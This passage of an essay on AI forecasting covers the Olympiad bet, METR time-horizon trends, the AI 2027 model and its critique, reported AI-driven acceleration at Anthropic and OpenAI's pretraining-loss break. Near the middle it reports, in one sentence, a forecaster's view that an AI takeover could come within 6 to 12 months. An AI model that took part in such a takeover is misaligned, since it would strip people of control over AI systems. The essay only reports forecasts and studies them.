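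This is a good reply, but it depends on how many people are working on the ability that matters. In 1903 a fair number of people were working on flight, but not many of them on heavier-than-air flight. Anyone who explains away a jump by saying that few people worked in the field has to choose the field's boundaries, which brings back the problem of reference class tennis.

### The Olympiad odds

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a near-term question on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano set out their predictions of whether an AI would reach gold-medal level by the 2025 contest. He gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which he got by doubling the Metaculus forecast of about 8%.

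In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. A Google DeepMind system also solved five. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, its model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

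Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but not by much. An AI winning gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's odds as on Christiano's, so someone who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of two-thirds. If no AI had won gold, the same person's probability for Christiano's view would have risen only from 50% to 52%, because the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in his favour. Moving from 50% to 99% would take seven independent results as favourable as the gold medal.

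The question also tested their theories only loosely. Yudkowsky hadn't derived his 16% from a model of how AI learns, and the gold medal wasn't a sudden jump, because Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level a year earlier. But Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, so he considered it important evidence about when such AI would arrive.

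### How METR measures a time horizon

AI systems tend to get nearly everything right on a test within a few years of its release, so a single test can't provide a long trend. In March 2025 METR, a Berkeley research group that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale that would last longer, which rated each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. One consists of 66 short steps that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. At the other end, a set called RE-Bench has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, had AI systems attempt them, and fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures:

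$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t=h$ the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the system's 50% time horizon. If $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI spends on them.

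GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by the AI company Anthropic in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. METR reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Going from one hour to a working month of about 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so the trend would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029. Many readers took this as a forecast of human-level AI. Second Thoughts objected that the study did not show this and, if anything, was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

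### A steeper trend that outgrew the tasks

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's later estimates, which use a revised set of tasks.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

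The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, close to the original trend, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Other estimates also show growth speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons* reports about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

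The seven-month doubling trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have predicted a horizon of 3.3 hours in February 2026. METR's original report also mentioned a possible faster trend since 2024, based on only six data points. A four-month doubling time would have predicted eight hours, and in this case the forecast based on only the recent data was more accurate.

The measurement has also become much less precise. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its abilities ended. As a result, METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Even 5 hours implies a doubling time of under five months since o1, so the trend has probably steepened. But Lee is right that the extra acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

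One likely cause of the steeper trend is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress around that time on three of four measures. The exception was an index of coding problems that systems get only five attempts to solve, without outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for. The choice of measure therefore affects whether a forecaster sees a break.

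Greenblatt's own forecasting shows how hard the timing was to predict. He had thought there were fairly compelling arguments that developers would scale up reinforcement learning and reach eight-hour horizons by August 2025. That didn't happen, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark six months later.

### Time horizons on real work

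Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but work inside a company is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, puts the 80% horizon, the length of task that AI completes with an 80% success rate, at about 16 minutes for real research work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's measurements with a general index of AI ability gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long.

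The essay also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula helps reconcile these findings. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, the formula gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. But the curve also flattens, with $\beta$ falling from 1 to about 0.66, so the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 17. This rough calculation from four numbers suggests that agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A forecaster who plots only one success rate will miss one of these two results.

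### AI 2027 and the curve that reaches infinity

Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly surpasses people. One of their forecasting methods extended METR's trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman programmer would need. They then added a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

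A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the remaining research would take 36 months at the normal pace, and AI makes research faster as it proceeds, from the normal speed at the beginning to five times that speed at the end. If $x$ is the progress so far, in months at the normal pace, and the speed rises in a straight line with $x$, the work takes

$$\int_0^{36}\frac{dx}{1+x/9}=9\ln 5\approx 14.5\text{ months}$$

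In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned a version of the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, even without AI doing any research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones fit into

$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=45\text{ months}$$

so the horizon is infinite in under four years, whatever it is today. Starting from one second instead of one hour doesn't change that date at all, and it delays a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, by only ten months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the delay would be 53 months. The measured horizon, which was supposed to anchor the forecast, hardly affects it.

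Titotal also argued that the data gave little support for this shape. The curve, extended backwards from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, puts a two-second horizon about eight years earlier, but the actual gap was six years.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, which moved its dates later, but he defended an accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that could do everything people can would have no finite horizon, because people can carry on with a project for as long as it takes. Going from one-year to two-year projects may also require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. These are reasonable grounds to expect the curve to bend upwards at some point, but they don't show that it is already bending or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The forecast date depends heavily on both assumptions.

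The forecasters later moved closer to titotal's view. They replaced the model at the end of 2025, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that basing the forecast on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

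Their dates had already moved both earlier and later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Newer measurements explain part of this change. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the 80% horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months. METR's *Notes* describe a simpler, eight-parameter model from February 2026, based on the same work, which predicted almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032.

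### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the group shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029.

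The main new evidence came from an 11-week METR investigation at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR plotted the test scores of all Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and found that the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It ruled out extra computing power as an explanation and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds it up by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

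METR's staff had not expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her Bio Anchors report had given a median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

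The cause is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

In November 2026, nostalgebraist suggested another possibility on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on a public index had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI were speeding up research everywhere, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time. The later benefit from reinforcement learning would explain a change of slope, but it wouldn't be a reason to expect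 the slope to keep rising, as it does in a feedback model. More data from both companies should help to tell the explanations apart.

The forecasters still disagree about dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. His earlier argument for gradual improvement was that weaker versions come before stronger ones, and they can still follow each other quickly.

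### The break in pretraining loss

Later in November OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on any particular task. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

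OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of the company's models on a sample of its code that they were not trained on. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

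Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. They relate loss, $L$, to the computation used in training, $C$:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some text is unpredictable. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the rest of the loss shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. If the rest starts at 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year, it falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third.

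For the loss to fall seven times faster under this law, effective compute would have to gain more than seven times as many orders of magnitude each year as before. Such a jump is less surprising because OpenAI had not been scaling up steadily. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that loss hardly changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Most of the improvement in those years came from training after pretraining.

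*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that the break reflects a delay. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as two years of research coming together. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a smaller extent, although AI has helped design its latest models.

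This makes the sevenfold figure less dramatic than it sounds. Between late 2022 and late 2026, loss fell by about 0.23, or roughly 0.06 a year, so the recent pace is under three times the average for the whole period. Even the "slow" period included a fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, as much as the fitted line gives for three and a half years, so a straight line describes that period poorly.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might come from the way OpenAI measured it. The sample of code is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024. That change can't easily explain a break in 2026, though.

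### What loss can and can't predict

A forecaster can extend the loss curve, but the curve doesn't show what a model with a given loss will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Yudkowsky made the same point about the graph. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the recent pace and nearly three years at the earlier one.

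Loss also doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also includes Anthropic's loss curve. The Chinese news site IT之家 gives some of the figures from Kaplan's post in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
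|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but was weaker than o1 and o3. Someone who forecast from loss alone would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and someone who followed only test scores between 2023 and 2025 might have missed that pretraining had stalled.

The relationship between loss and ability could also weaken once people start to rely on it, as in Lucas's example of inflation and employment. Pachocki wants developers to agree on loss limits that they won't cross until they can monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that developers could get around such limits, since a model that never used the letter Z could have a higher loss and still be extremely capable.

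Some observers expected pretraining to recover. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* predicted that training runs would probably start growing again, possibly "with a vengeance", because companies were still building data centres. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also argued that the lull was temporary. Neither predicted how far loss would fall or when. Both got the direction right by reasoning loosely about causes, much as Yudkowsky would expect of the weak inside view. Extrapolating a straight line from the previous three years would have missed the break in the trend.

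Feedback models predict an acceleration like this one, but it supports them less than that match suggests. If OpenAI is right about the causes, most of it would have happened without help from AI. Lifland and colleagues, who had built a feedback model, called the amount of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic "very unexpected".

### Scored forecasts from tournaments

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting tournament that covered MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had almost no earlier scores to extrapolate from.

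In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored four AI questions from its 2022 tournament. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
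| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Forecasters made the same mistake in 2026 about the Millennium Problems.

The tournament's simple trend-extending algorithm beat the median forecast, but that comparison covered questions on many subjects, so it doesn't show how the algorithm did on AI alone. METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison for AI. The original trend, which doubled every seven months, would have reached 12 hours in about March 2027, 13 months after Claude Opus 4.6 did. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035, ten years late, and AI experts expected it in 2030, five years late. The trend had the advantage of starting three years later, from measurements that nobody had in 2022.
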